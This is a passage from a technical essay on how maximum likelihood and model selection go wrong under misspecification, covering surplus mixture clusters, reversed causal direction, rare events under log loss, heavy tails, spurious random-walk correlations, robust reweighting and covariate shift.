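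The arithmetic of the previous example gives a good idea of why the result holds, although the proof does not use BIC. Suppose all the data come from one group with a Laplace distribution. The best single Gaussian has a KL divergence of 0.072 nats from the truth, or about 720 nats over 10,000 observations. A second component adds three parameters (its mean, variance and share of the data), which increase the BIC penalty by about 14 nats. BIC therefore favors adding the component if it recovers more than about a fiftieth of the loss. No finite number of Gaussians reproduces the Laplace distribution exactly, so some loss always remains, and a large enough sample will justify yet another component.

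Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to simulated data from one or two groups, with between 50 and 10,000 observations. When the groups were Gaussian, the posterior concentrated on the correct number of groups. When they were Laplace, it shifted to larger numbers as the data grew. It did the same when the data came from two Gaussian groups with 1 per cent contamination from a Laplace distribution. Dewaskar (2024), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-Weighting Data*, gives a similar example with two slightly skewed groups and sums up the problem as "Slightly wrong models + Big-data = Brittleness".

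They found the pattern in real data too. With 100 cells from the brains of mice, the posterior number of clusters matched the accepted number of cell types, but it rose as they added more of the 3,008 cells available. Their model was deliberately simple, and a biologist could object to using it to count cell types. A better description of the groups would presumably delay the growth, but by the theorem only an exactly correct one would prevent it.

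The surplus clusters make the estimated distribution more accurate, which is useful for predicting new measurements from the same source. But they are misleading if the reader assumes that each cluster represents a kind of cell.

### When the wrong causal direction has the higher likelihood

To decide which of two variables causes the other, some researchers fit one model in which X causes Y and another in which Y causes X, then pick the one with the higher likelihood. A common model is effect = f(cause) + noise, where f is a flexible curve and the noise is independent of the cause. If the assumed noise distribution is correct and f is not a straight line, usually only the model with the correct causal direction can match the true distribution, so with enough data it will have the higher likelihood. If the assumed noise distribution is wrong, neither model may be able to match the true distribution.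 With enough data, the model with the smaller KL divergence from the true distribution will then have the higher likelihood, even if its causal direction is wrong.

*On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (Schultheiss and Bühlmann, 2022) shows that in one important case it almost never is. Suppose Y = βX + noise, and the analyst wrongly assumes that the noise is Gaussian. The likelihood of each causal direction then depends on the variance of the supposed cause multiplied by the variance of the error in predicting the supposed effect. The direction with the smaller product has the higher likelihood.

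If the analyst fits straight lines, the two directions tie exactly, because the product depends only on the variances and covariance of X and Y. Flexible curves don't improve the fit in the causal direction, where the best curve is a straight line. But when the noise is not Gaussian, the best prediction of X from Y is usually curved, so fitting a curve reduces the prediction error and gives the wrong direction the higher likelihood.

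This result holds in the limit of unlimited data. When X and the noise are both uniform between −1 and 1 and β = 3, the product of variances is 7 per cent smaller in the wrong direction. That corresponds to 0.038 nats per observation, or 38 nats per thousand observations. The model leaves out the shape of the noise, and that shape allows the curve in the wrong direction to achieve the smaller product.

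Real data can show the same reversal. Solar radiation warms the air, but when Schultheiss and Bühlmann compared Gaussian likelihoods on measurements of radiation and temperature, the model with temperature as the cause had the higher likelihood. The method chose the right direction for the day of the year and the temperature between April and September. Temperature rises and then falls over those months, so the date is hard to predict from the temperature, and a model in which temperature causes the date fits badly. When they used only the first half of the year, in which temperature mostly rises, that wrong model had a slightly higher likelihood than the right one.

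Sun and Schulte (2023), in *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models*, tested a broader class of models in which the size of the noise may also depend on the cause. They simulated datasets of 10,000 observations in which X caused Y, and rescaled every variable to variance 1. They varied the size of the true noise and whether it was Gaussian or uniform. The likelihood methods always assumed Gaussian noise.

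They compared these methods with independence testing, which fits the same models but picks the direction in which the residuals depend less on the supposed cause. Each accuracy in the table is the share of ten datasets for which a method found the right direction. The two likelihood methods had identical scores, and the last column shows one of the two independence methods.

| Noise scale | Likelihood, Gaussian noise | Likelihood, uniform noise | Independence testing, uniform noise |
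|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

With ten datasets per cell, the difference between 60 and 70 per cent is a single dataset, but the fall to 10 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, is hard to attribute to chance. Sun and Schulte attribute the fall to what they call misleading conditional variances, which occur when Y varies more at a given X than X does at a given Y. Smaller conditional variances go with higher likelihoods, so these cases favour the wrong direction. The causal direction still has the higher likelihood when the noise is correctly specified, but it may not when the noise is misspecified.

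In a larger set of 336 misspecified settings, the likelihood method was right less than half the time in 86 per cent and never right in 33 per cent. Its accuracy often fell as the samples grew. These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, because many of the settings differ only in how the experimenters configured the neural networks, and most of the simulated datasets had misleading variances.

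A benchmark of 99 real pairs of variables is more representative, and about 40 per cent of the pairs have misleading variances. The likelihood method was 73 per cent accurate on this benchmark, and independence testing with the same kind of model was 82 per cent accurate. Sun and Schulte also found that likelihood needs less data when its assumption about the noise is correct, so the choice between the methods depends on how much one trusts that assumption.

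### Adding the missing term

Adding x² fixed the problem caused by fitting a straight line to the parabola, and one reader of Steinhardt's post argued that a capable learner would find such a term on its own. It would try other kinds of curve, quickly find that a quadratic fits best, and keep considering alternatives until one appeared to be well-specified.

The reader is right about the electricity example, where a learner that tries the correct term, X², will adopt it even with S already in the model. Adding X² gains about 0.083 nats per observation, or 83 nats at n = 1,000, so the evidence for it also grows linearly with the data. Once X² is included, S adds only half a nat, like any other useless parameter.

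However, the analyst has to think of trying it, and the proxy makes that less likely. If the rest of S is noise unrelated to X, including S in the model reduces the curve in a plot of the residuals against X to 36 per cent of its strength. A dataset with many inputs also has many candidate terms. Kuang and colleagues left out a product of three inputs, and a dataset with 100 inputs has 161,700 such products. Large neural networks can represent many missing terms without anyone specifying them, but many different predictors may then fit the training data equally well.

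The corresponding fix for causal direction is to stop assuming Gaussian noise. Schultheiss and Bühlmann note that if the analyst estimates the noise distributions instead, the true direction again has the highest likelihood with unlimited data, but estimation is harder. *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (2023) proposes a method for nonlinear relations that does not depend on the form of the noise. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a measure of how concisely each direction describes the data.

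The dataset must also measure the missing term accurately. Suppose the town's thermometer adds random error with a variance of 0.25 to X. The square of the recorded temperature then has a correlation of only 0.8 with the square of the true temperature, so it is no better a proxy than S. A model that includes both divides the weight between them, and the coefficient of S falls only from 0.57 to 0.34.

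In the cold-drinks example, the dataset doesn't include temperature, and no transformation of the recorded columns will supply it. A learner that tries every possible curve will still use the awning, because the awning does help predict purchases given the other recorded columns. Its model may even be well-specified in the strict sense, since it can match the true distribution of purchases given the recorded inputs. The learner would then stop searching, even though its model will fail when the owner starts leaving the awning out all winter. To do better, it would need a record of the temperature, or sales from a period when the awning no longer followed the weather.

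## How accidents of one sample enter the fit

The half-nat average gain from a useless variable depends on the model making correct assumptions about noise. Many simple models assume that the noise has thin tails, meaning that extreme observations are very rare, and that the observations are independent. If either assumption is false, a few observations or a chance resemblance between two series can largely determine the fit.

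### Rare events under log loss

Log loss has no upper limit, so one observation to which a model gives a very low probability can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose the context always determines the outcome. Model A gives the correct outcome a probability of 1 in 99 per cent of contexts, but only 0.000001 in the remaining 1 per cent. Model B gives it about 0.95 in every context. The average log loss is 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.138 nats for A and 0.05 for B, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects B. Yet predictions sampled from A would be right 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for B.

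If A gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.01 in the rare contexts, it would have the lower average log loss, at 0.046. For most practical purposes, this version of A would be as useless in those contexts as the original.

In a small sample, the choice between A and B depends on luck. Over 100 observations, B's total loss is 5 nats, while a single rare context adds 13.8 nats to A's. B therefore wins if at least one observation comes from a rare context, which has a 63 per cent chance of happening. Otherwise A makes no errors and wins. With 1,000 observations, B wins about 99 per cent of the time.

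Maximum likelihood can also create this kind of overconfidence. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening has a 37 per cent chance of never happening in 100 observations. The maximum likelihood estimate of its probability is then zero, so its first occurrence will have infinite log loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the expected KL divergence of the estimate is therefore infinite, even though the mistake affects only 1 per cent of cases.

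Chen and colleagues consider language models that produce several answers to a question, from which a checker picks the best. If the model gives a good answer far too little probability, that answer will probably never appear. They therefore measure the share of responses, drawn from the true distribution, to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. They call this share the coverage profile, and lower values are better. For the model that treats the 1 per cent event as impossible, the coverage profile is 0.01 at every N above about 1.

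In one experiment, networks were trained to find paths through layered graphs. In 94 per cent of the graphs, only one path was valid. Another 5 per cent had many valid paths, and the correct one followed a rule too hard for the network to learn from the available data. As the paths grew from 8 to 24 intermediate layers, the KL divergence rose in proportion, but the coverage profile did not. A network that guessed between two valid nodes at half of the layers would lose 2.8 nats on each difficult graph with 8 layers and 8.3 nats on each with 24. At 24 layers, the difficult 5 per cent would therefore add 0.42 nats to the average loss over all graphs.

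Chen and colleagues' main theorems assume a well-specified model, but an appendix gives two results for misspecified ones. The favourable result applies when the parameter set is convex and the probability of each outcome is a concave function of the parameters, as in mixtures of fixed distributions with adjustable weights. With enough data, the share of responses whose probability the maximum likelihood fit underestimates by a factor of N is little more than the share whose probability the KL-closest model underestimates by a factor of just under N/2. This holds even if the KL-closest model is far from the truth, but it compares the fit only with that model, whose own coverage may be poor.

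The unfavourable result is an example with two models and two contexts, where the outcome is always a fair coin toss. Suppose, for illustration, that one context occurs only once in about 440 cases. Model 1 is exact in the rare context but gives heads a probability of 18 per cent in the common one. Model 2 is exact in the common context but gives heads a probability of one in two million in the rare one. Model 1 never understates a probability by more than a factor of 2.7, so its coverage is perfect for any N above 2.7. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood nevertheless chooses Model 2 with probability at least one quarter at any sample size. With these numbers, the expected extra log loss is 0.25 nats for Model 1 and 0.015 for Model 2, so the probability of choosing Model 2 approaches one as the data grow.

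The model with rare failures had the lower likelihood in the first example and the higher likelihood in the second. A rare failure adds its frequency times the logarithm of the error to the average log loss, and logarithms grow slowly. The rare context would have to make up about 4 per cent of cases before Model 1 had the higher likelihood. Log loss therefore doesn't protect rare cases in general, although a few of them can determine the fit.

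### Thin tails

Under a Gaussian model, log loss grows with the square of the distance from the mean. An observation ten standard deviations away adds 50 nats more loss than one at the mean, so fitting will shift or widen the Gaussian to reduce that loss. Such observations practically never occur in Gaussian data, but they can occur in data with much heavier tails, such as business profits.

Dewaskar describes a study of small loans in Mexico by Angelucci and colleagues (2015), who surveyed 16,560 households. The least squares estimate of the effect of access to credit on the average household's profit is −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Broderick, Giordano and Meager found that removing one household changes the estimate to +0.4 and the standard error to 3.19. Removing 15 households makes the effect statistically significant.

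If about half of the households lived in areas with access to the loans, one household's profit must have differed from the average by roughly 40,000 dollars in a fortnight. That household also accounted for about 70 per cent of the estimated variance of the effect. The original standard error was large enough to give readers reason not to take the estimate of −4.55 seriously, but they would not have known that so much of the uncertainty came from one household.

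Contamination can also distort the shape of a fit. Dewaskar simulated 1,000 observations from two equal Gaussian groups, centred at −2.5 and 2.5 with standard deviations of 0.25, and replaced 5 per cent of them with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Under the true groups, the log-likelihood of each replaced value would be on average about 33 nats lower than that of a value at the centre of a group. The likelihood is much higher if one group widens to cover all the replaced values, although its mean then moves to about 2.3 in absolute value and its standard deviation more than triples, to about 0.8.

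### How much a wrong model overfits

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) corrects for overfitting by counting parameters. In 1976 Kei Takeuchi generalised it to models that may be wrong. His criterion estimates how much lower a fitted model's log loss is on its training data than on the same amount of new data.

*Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) derives the result by splitting the gap into three parts, each an average per observation. As before, θ̂ is the estimate, θ* is the pseudo-true parameter, J is the expected curvature of the log loss, and K is the variance of its gradient.

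1. On the training data, θ̂ has a lower loss than θ*, by about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*), because θ̂ minimises the training loss.
2. θ* has the same expected loss on training data and new data, because it does not depend on the sample. This part is zero on average.
3. On new data, θ̂ has a higher expected loss than θ*, again by about ½(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*), because θ* minimises the expected loss.

The sum is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*). Since the covariance of θ̂ is approximately J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, the expected value of this sum is tr(J⁻¹K)/n, where tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Over n observations, the expected overfitting is therefore

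tr(J⁻¹K).

*Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) notes that if the model is right, J = K and the expression equals the number of parameters. Takeuchi's correction then reduces to Akaike's. The two corrections can differ greatly when the model is wrong. For example, a Gaussian model with its variance fixed at 1 has one parameter, but if the data have variance 4, it overfits as much as a correct model with four parameters.

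Suppose the analyst fits both the mean and the variance of a normal distribution. J is diagonal, so each parameter contributes separately. The mean contributes 1, because the fitted variance matches the true one. The variance contributes (kurtosis − 1)/2, which is larger when the squared deviations vary more. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the square of the variance. The total is 1 + (kurtosis − 1)/2.

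| True distribution | Kurtosis | Expected overfitting (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Normal | 3 | 2 |
| Laplace | 6 | 3.5 |
| Normal, but 1% of the data have 10 times the standard deviation | 76.5 | 39 |

A wrong model can therefore overfit less than a correct one, as it does with uniform data, where squared deviations vary little. But in the last row, a wrong model with two parameters overfits as much as a correct model with 39 would. AIC would correct for only about a twentieth of this overfitting.

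The formula is a large-sample average, and it's hard to use in the cases where it matters most. About 37 per cent of samples of 100 from the contaminated distribution contain none of the widely spread observations. In those samples the estimated kurtosis is near 3, so Takeuchi's correction is near 2, the same as Akaike's. The fitted standard deviation is then near 1, and the analyst can't tell from the sample that the fit's average log loss on new observations is about 0.15 nats higher than that of the best normal distribution.

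Inverting J is also impractical for large neural networks, because it has a row for every parameter. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) approximates the trace using only the diagonals of the two matrices, which leaves out interactions between parameters.

### Unrelated series that move together

Multiplying the probabilities of separate observations assumes that they are independent given the model, but successive values in a time series often are not. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, over the years 1866 to 1911. *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox* (2016) quotes him calling such a correlation "simply sheer nonsense". Yule attributed such correlations to his series not being random samples, and he reproduced them with artificial random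 walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step.

Clive Granger and Paul Newbold brought the problem to economists' attention in 1974. They simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The relationship was significant at the nominal 5 per cent level in about three quarters of the pairs. With five unrelated random walks as inputs instead of one, the rate was about 96 per cent. With 100 simulations, the first figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is far too small to explain its distance from 5 per cent.

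Peter Phillips explained the result in 1986. A long random walk, rescaled to fit a fixed interval, looks like a path of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. As *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) recounts, the sample correlation therefore approaches the correlation between two independent Brownian paths rather than zero. That correlation can take any value between −1 and 1, and its standard deviation is about 0.49, from a variance that Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated in 2017. The usual test multiplies the correlation by roughly the square root of the sample size, so the probability of a false positive approaches one as the series get longer.

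An unrelated random walk can raise the likelihood as much as a strong proxy does. If the analyst treats 1,000 observations as independent, a correlation of 0.5 raises the log-likelihood by 144 nats, far more than the BIC penalty.

The correlation is still an accident of the sample, since a new pair of random walks would have a different one. But observing the same pair for longer does not remove it, because a longer random walk is statistically similar in shape to a short one stretched out. Observing more independent pairs would help, such as the same two variables in countries with unrelated histories.

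Replacing the values with their ranks doesn't help either. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) studies two common rank correlations, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. The limiting standard deviation is 0.47 for rho and 0.33 for tau, but the two coefficients use different scales, so the smaller number doesn't mean that tau is safer. In simulations with 2,000 observations, nominal 5 per cent tests based on either coefficient wrongly rejected independence for about 94 per cent of pairs. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) shows that distance correlation, which can detect any kind of dependence between random variables, has the same problem.

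Series that tend to return to their average are less extreme. Consider two unrelated autoregressive series, in which each value is α times the previous one plus independent noise. In large samples, the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series is

(1/n) · (1 + 2 Σ ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k)),

where ρₓ(k) and ρᵧ(k) are the correlations of each series with itself k steps earlier, and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For these series ρₓ(k) = ρᵧ(k) = αᵏ, so the variance is (1 + α²)/(1 − α²) divided by n. Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, prove that the distribution approaches a normal one. Their numerical limit for α = 0.1 is 1.0202, which agrees with the formula.

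With α = 0.9, the variance of the sample correlation is 9.5 times what it would be for independent observations, so 100 observations estimate the correlation about as precisely as 10 independent ones would. At n = 100 the sample correlation has a standard deviation of 0.31, but the usual test's threshold for significance is about 0.20 in either direction, so the test gives a false positive about 53 per cent of the time.

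| Coefficient α | Variance relative to independent data | Equivalent number of independent observations (n = 100) | False positives in a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 60 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 22 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 10 | 53% |

These percentages are large-sample approximations. More data doesn't lower them, because the test's threshold and the correlation shrink at the same rate. With 10,000 observations and α = 0.9, the test still rejects about 53 per cent of the time, although the correlation is usually within 0.06 of zero and hardly affects predictions. With random walks, the correlation stays large as the sample grows.

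Takeuchi's result also covers this case if K includes the covariances between gradients at different times. When both the input and the noise have α = 0.9, one useless input contributes 9.5 to the expected overfitting instead of 1. The average gain in log-likelihood on the training data is half of that, about 4.8 nats, while the BIC penalty at n = 100 is 2.3 nats. Selection by BIC would include the unrelated series about half the time.

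The variance formula also shows that this happens only when both series are dependent over time. If either series has independent values, every product ρₓ(k)ρᵧ(k) is zero and the ordinary test is valid in large samples.

### Reducing the influence of improbable observations

One remedy for heavy tails is to assume a distribution that has them, such as the Laplace distribution. Ayanendranath Basu and three co-authors proposed a more general method in 1998. They keep the original model but replace the KL divergence with the density power divergence. The method chooses θ to minimise

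∫ p(y; θ)^(1+β) dy − (1 + 1/β) · (1/n) Σ p(yᵢ; θ)^β.

The positive constant β controls how robust the method is. Differentiating the second term gives each observation's gradient a weight of p(yᵢ; θ)^β, so observations that are improbable under the model have little influence. The integral adjusts for this weighting, so the estimate still converges to the true parameter when the model is right. As β approaches zero, the method becomes maximum likelihood.

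When the model is a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, and β = 0.5, an observation two standard deviations from the mean gets 37 per cent of the weight of one at the mean, and an observation ten away gets practically none. On normal data, the variance of the estimated mean is 1.19/n, compared with 1/n for maximum likelihood, so the robust method needs 19 per cent more data for the same precision. If 1 per cent of the data have a standard deviation of 10, the variance is 1.21/n for the robust method and 1.99/n for maximum likelihood. A smaller β reduces the loss of precision on normal data, to about 1 per cent at β = 0.1.

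Weights can also fall more gradually. *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting* (2016) gives each observation a weight of (a − 1)/(b + its log loss), where a and b are constants from a prior on the weights. With a = 2 and b = 1, an observation ten standard deviations from the mean has about 1/27 the weight of one at the mean.

Dewaskar and his collaborators use optimistic reweighting, which they derived from coarsened posteriors, a way of making Bayesian inference robust. The analyst assumes that up to a fraction ε of the data may be corrupted. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

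1. Given the current parameters, find the weights that bring the data as close as possible to the model in KL divergence, moving no more than a fraction ε of the total weight.
2. Given these weights, fit the parameters by weighted maximum likelihood.

A procedure can set ε from the data. In the loan study it gave ε = 0.005, and the method reduced the weight of the 1 per cent of households with the most extreme profits. The estimated effect was +0.6 dollars per fortnight and changed little for somewhat larger or smaller ε. The method also improved the clustering of 531 cells from seven known cell lines, especially among the cells that it did not treat as outliers. The comparison restricted to those cells is biased in the method's favour, because the model describes them best.

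The stable estimate for the loans measures something slightly different. If access to credit helps a few households build very profitable businesses and does little for the rest, much of the effect is in the extreme profits. A government that wants to know the programme's total benefit needs to include them, even though they make the estimate noisy. Someone interested in a typical borrower may be right to prefer the stable estimate of 0.6.

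Any method that weights data by their probability under the model cannot distinguish a recording error from a rare event that the model fails to describe. Suppose an analyst uses optimistic reweighting with ε = 0.01 to choose between models A and B. The algorithm can remove the 1 per cent of contexts where A fails, so that A fits the rest perfectly and is chosen. This is a good result if those contexts were typing errors, but a terrible one if they were emergencies, because the chosen model fails in them.

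Optimistic reweighting also leaves some ambiguity that more data cannot remove. If the true distribution is normal with standard deviation 1 and the analyst sets ε to 0.05, the method cannot distinguish means within about 0.125 of the true one. Maximum likelihood would converge to the true mean as the sample grows. The robustness is worth this loss if contamination is likely, but optimistic reweighting is a poor default when the model is being built for the rare cases.

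### Allowing for dependence over time

Analysts often deal with random walks by differencing, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous one. In Xie and Zhu's simulations, this removed the problem. The average squared correlation between the random walks stayed near 0.24, but between their changes it was 0.010 with 100 observations and 0.002 with 500, close to the 1/n expected of independent data. Differencing also reduced the rate of false positives for the autoregressive series with α = 0.9 from 53 per cent to about 5 per cent.

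However, differencing can hide real relationships. Suppose y equals x plus noise that is independent from one time to the next, x has α = 0.9, and x and the noise have equal variance. The correlation between x and y is 0.71, but the correlation between their changes is only 0.30, because differencing removes most of the slow movement in x and doubles the variance of the noise. Differencing was also unnecessary here, since the ordinary regression of y on x was already valid with independent noise.

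Economists call series cointegrated when each wanders but they never drift far apart, as with the prices of the same good in two cities. A regression on the changes alone ignores how the gap between them tends to close, which may be what the researcher wants to study.

The alternative is to keep the original values and model the dependence. For two series with α = 0.9 and 100 observations, a correct 5 per cent test would require a correlation beyond about 0.60 instead of 0.20. Many real relationships would fail that test because the data contain little information about them. Random walks require even stricter thresholds. Xie and Zhu obtained 0.81 for Spearman's rho and 0.60 for Kendall's tau, which kept false positives near 5 per cent in their simulations. They also describe two random walks in which each step of one is a function of the squared step of the other, so the steps are dependent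 but uncorrelated. Even with unlimited data, the corrected tests detect this dependence no more often than they give false positives.

The accuracy of the corrected threshold also depends on the model of the dependence. Estimates of α tend to be too low in short series. With 100 observations, a true value of 0.9 typically gives an estimate of about 0.86. An analyst who used 0.86 would set the threshold near 0.51 and get false positives about 10 per cent of the time.

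## When the fitted model meets a different distribution

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs come from a new distribution but the outcome depends on them exactly as before. The source is the distribution that supplied the data, and the target is the one where the analyst will use the model. Maximum likelihood is close to the best possible method under covariate shift if the model is well specified. A misspecified model can fail badly, as a line fitted to a parabola on [0, 1] does on [1, 2].

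### Covariate shift with a correct model

The Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log loss when the data come from the model. Its average over the source inputs, I_S, measures how precisely the source data determine the parameters. Its average over the target inputs, I_T, measures how much an error in the parameters increases the log loss on the target.

1. If the model is right, the source and the target have the same true parameter. J and K both equal I_S, so the sandwich formula reduces to a covariance of I_S⁻¹/n around that parameter.
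2. An error of δ in the parameters raises the expected log loss on the target by about ½δᵀI_Tδ.
3. Averaging over the possible errors gives an expected extra loss of about tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n).

Without a shift, the trace is the number of parameters, d, and the extra loss is d/(2n).

Ge, Tang and colleagues prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) that no method can improve on maximum likelihood in this setting by more than a constant factor. Once the sample is large enough, their upper bound for maximum likelihood is of order tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Their lower bound, tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), applies to every method's worst-case error over a small region of possible parameters. Hidetoshi Shimodaira had shown in 2000 that plain maximum likelihood is the best of a class of weighted methods in very large samples. The newer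 result covers all methods and finite samples, and it holds even when some inputs are far more probable under the target distribution than under the source.

For linear regression with d independent standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, the trace equals a² + σ²d when the target inputs have standard deviation σ and their means have moved by a total distance a. With ten inputs, σ = 1 and a = 5, the trace is 35, compared with 10 if the means hadn't moved, so the analyst needs 3.5 times as much data for the same accuracy.

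The error also grows when the inputs move in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. In a logistic regression example from Ge and colleagues, the inputs move a distance r in such a direction, and the error is of order (d + r²)/n. In a finite sample the fitted coefficients in that direction are not exactly zero, and moving the inputs a long way magnifies the mistake. An irrelevant variable can therefore increase the error after a shift even if the model is correct. This is overfitting, though, and it disappears as the sample grows.

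Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because modern models have so many parameters that they can approximate any true distribution. But their theorem also requires I_S to be invertible, so the source data must determine every parameter. Models this large often violate that condition, because many parameter settings fit the source equally well.

### Weighting the likelihood

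When the model is wrong, maximum likelihood can converge to parameters that predict badly on the target distribution. Ge and colleagues prove this with an example where Y = X² + noise and the analyst fits a line through the origin, y = βx. The inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is −10 in the source and 10 in the target. The best slope for the target is 10.2, but maximum likelihood on the source data converges to −10.2. At x = 10, the fitted line predicts −102, while the true average of Y is 100.

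Shimodaira's remedy is to weight the likelihood.

1. For each observed input x, calculate w(x), the density of the target inputs at x divided by the density of the source inputs.
2. Multiply the log loss of each observation by its weight.
3. Choose the parameters that minimise the weighted average.

Under covariate shift, the expected weighted loss on the source equals the expected unweighted loss on the target. The weighted estimate therefore converges to the target's pseudo-true parameter, provided the source covers all the target inputs.

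In the example above, w(x) = e^(20x), and weighting gives the right slope in the limit of infinite data. No real dataset would come close to that limit, because the probability of a source input above zero is less than 10⁻²³. With a million observations, the largest input would typically be about −5. It would receive nearly all the weight, so the fitted slope would also be about −5.

For a milder shift, suppose the model Y = βX + noise is correct, the noise has variance 1, and the inputs move from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1). The average of X² is I_S = 1 on the source and I_T = 5 on the target, so plain maximum likelihood has an error constant of 5.

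The weights are w(x) = e^(2x−2), so an observation at x = 3 counts 403 times as much as one at x = 0. For weighted likelihood, a version of the sandwich formula applies, and the error constant is

E[w(X)²X²] / E[w(X)X²] = 17e⁴/5 ≈ 186,

where both averages are over the source. Weighting therefore needs about 37 times as much data as plain maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy, and here it corrects nothing, because the plain estimate already converges to the true slope.

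The factor of 37 applies only to very large samples. Much of the variance in the formula comes from inputs near 4, and only about three in 100,000 source inputs exceed 4. In a sample of a thousand, the penalty is smaller but still severalfold. Ge and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee for weighted likelihood doesn't cover this example, because it requires an upper limit on the weights.

Ge and colleagues also describe a misspecified case in which weighting is optimal up to a constant. The source inputs are spread evenly over a large ball and the target inputs over a smaller ball inside it, and the relation between inputs and outputs may differ inside and outside the small ball. Observations from outside the small ball then provide no information about the target, and weighting correctly discards them. This proves that weighting is sometimes the best method, but they chose the distributions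 to produce that result.

### Correcting part of the way

Shimodaira also considered weaker corrections, which raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the example where the inputs move from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1), raising the weights to the power λ fits the line as if the inputs came from N(2λ, 1). Suppose the true relation has a slight curve, Y = X + 0.1X² + noise, which a line through the origin cannot match exactly.

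| Power of the weights | Error constant if the relation is straight | Slope with the slight curve, unlimited data | Excess squared error on the target from that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain likelihood) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 186 | 1.28 | 0 |

Taking the square root of the weights removes 92 per cent of the excess error and gives an error constant less than a tenth of that for full weighting. The best power to raise the weights to depends on how wrong the model is, which the analyst does not know.

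In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit the model with eleven powers from 0 to 1 and average the fits, in proportions that minimise an estimate of the error on the target. This needs inputs from the target but no outcomes. They prove that with a wrong model the average eventually does as well as the best possible mixture of these fits, if the weights have an upper limit. With a correct model, a sufficiently strong penalty moves the average towards plain least squares.

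In their misspecified simulations, a linear model omitted two cubic terms and a product of two inputs. Plain least squares did particularly well with few, noisy observations, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell. The average was competitive throughout.

They also predicted the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 with a linear model fitted to births in 2016. The table below shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same trial, averaged over 1,000 trials, in thousandths of a square kilogram.

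| Births in the source sample | Plain least squares | Full weighting | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Model averaging had the smallest error at every sample size, and full weighting did worse than no weighting. The differences are tiny in practice. Birth weights have a standard deviation of roughly half a kilogram, so the gap of 0.9 between averaging and plain least squares at 50 births is well under 1 per cent of their variance.

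In *TILT*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) avoid calculating weights by fitting the sum of two functions, f + b, to the source data, with a penalty of λ times the average of b² over the target inputs. They then discard b and predict with f. The penalty on b is small where the target has few inputs, so b can fit whatever f cannot fit there. This leaves f free to fit the region where target inputs are common.

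With unlimited data and a flexible enough b, this is equivalent to replacing each weight w with w/(1 + λw), which never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, an observation at x = 3 in the earlier example would have a weight of 8.5 instead of 54.6.

Yamamoto and Wainwright fitted a cubic polynomial to a relation that also had a rapidly varying local part, using 320 observations from the source and 320 inputs from the target. Their method had a lower target error than weighted likelihood at every size of shift they tested, even though they gave weighted likelihood the exact weights. In another test, a network with only 16 hidden units predicted from 4,096 inputs. Weighted likelihood deteriorated rapidly as the shift grew, and their method was the most stable.

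They also trained a small network to classify photographs and tested it on darkened, blurred versions. At moderate and large shifts, two variants of their method gave higher accuracy than either ordinary training or training the small network to imitate a larger one. With no shift, one variant had a slightly higher loss than either of those methods.

These gains are probably larger than the method would achieve in practice. In both network experiments, Yamamoto and Wainwright used labelled target data to tune the methods, but the method is meant for people who have no such labels. They also designed the shifts themselves and acknowledge that the method needs testing on natural ones.

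### What reweighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot help where the source has no data. In the parabola example, weighting observations from [0, 1] does not provide any from [1, 2]. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) state a lemma that the source distribution leaves the probabilities of the outcomes completely arbitrary at inputs outside its range. Yamamoto and Wainwright's method stays stable by giving such inputs a weight of zero, and so ignoring them.

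A correct parametric model can still predict in a region where the source data cannot test it, because its parameters are the same everywhere. The analyst then depends entirely on the model being correct in that region.

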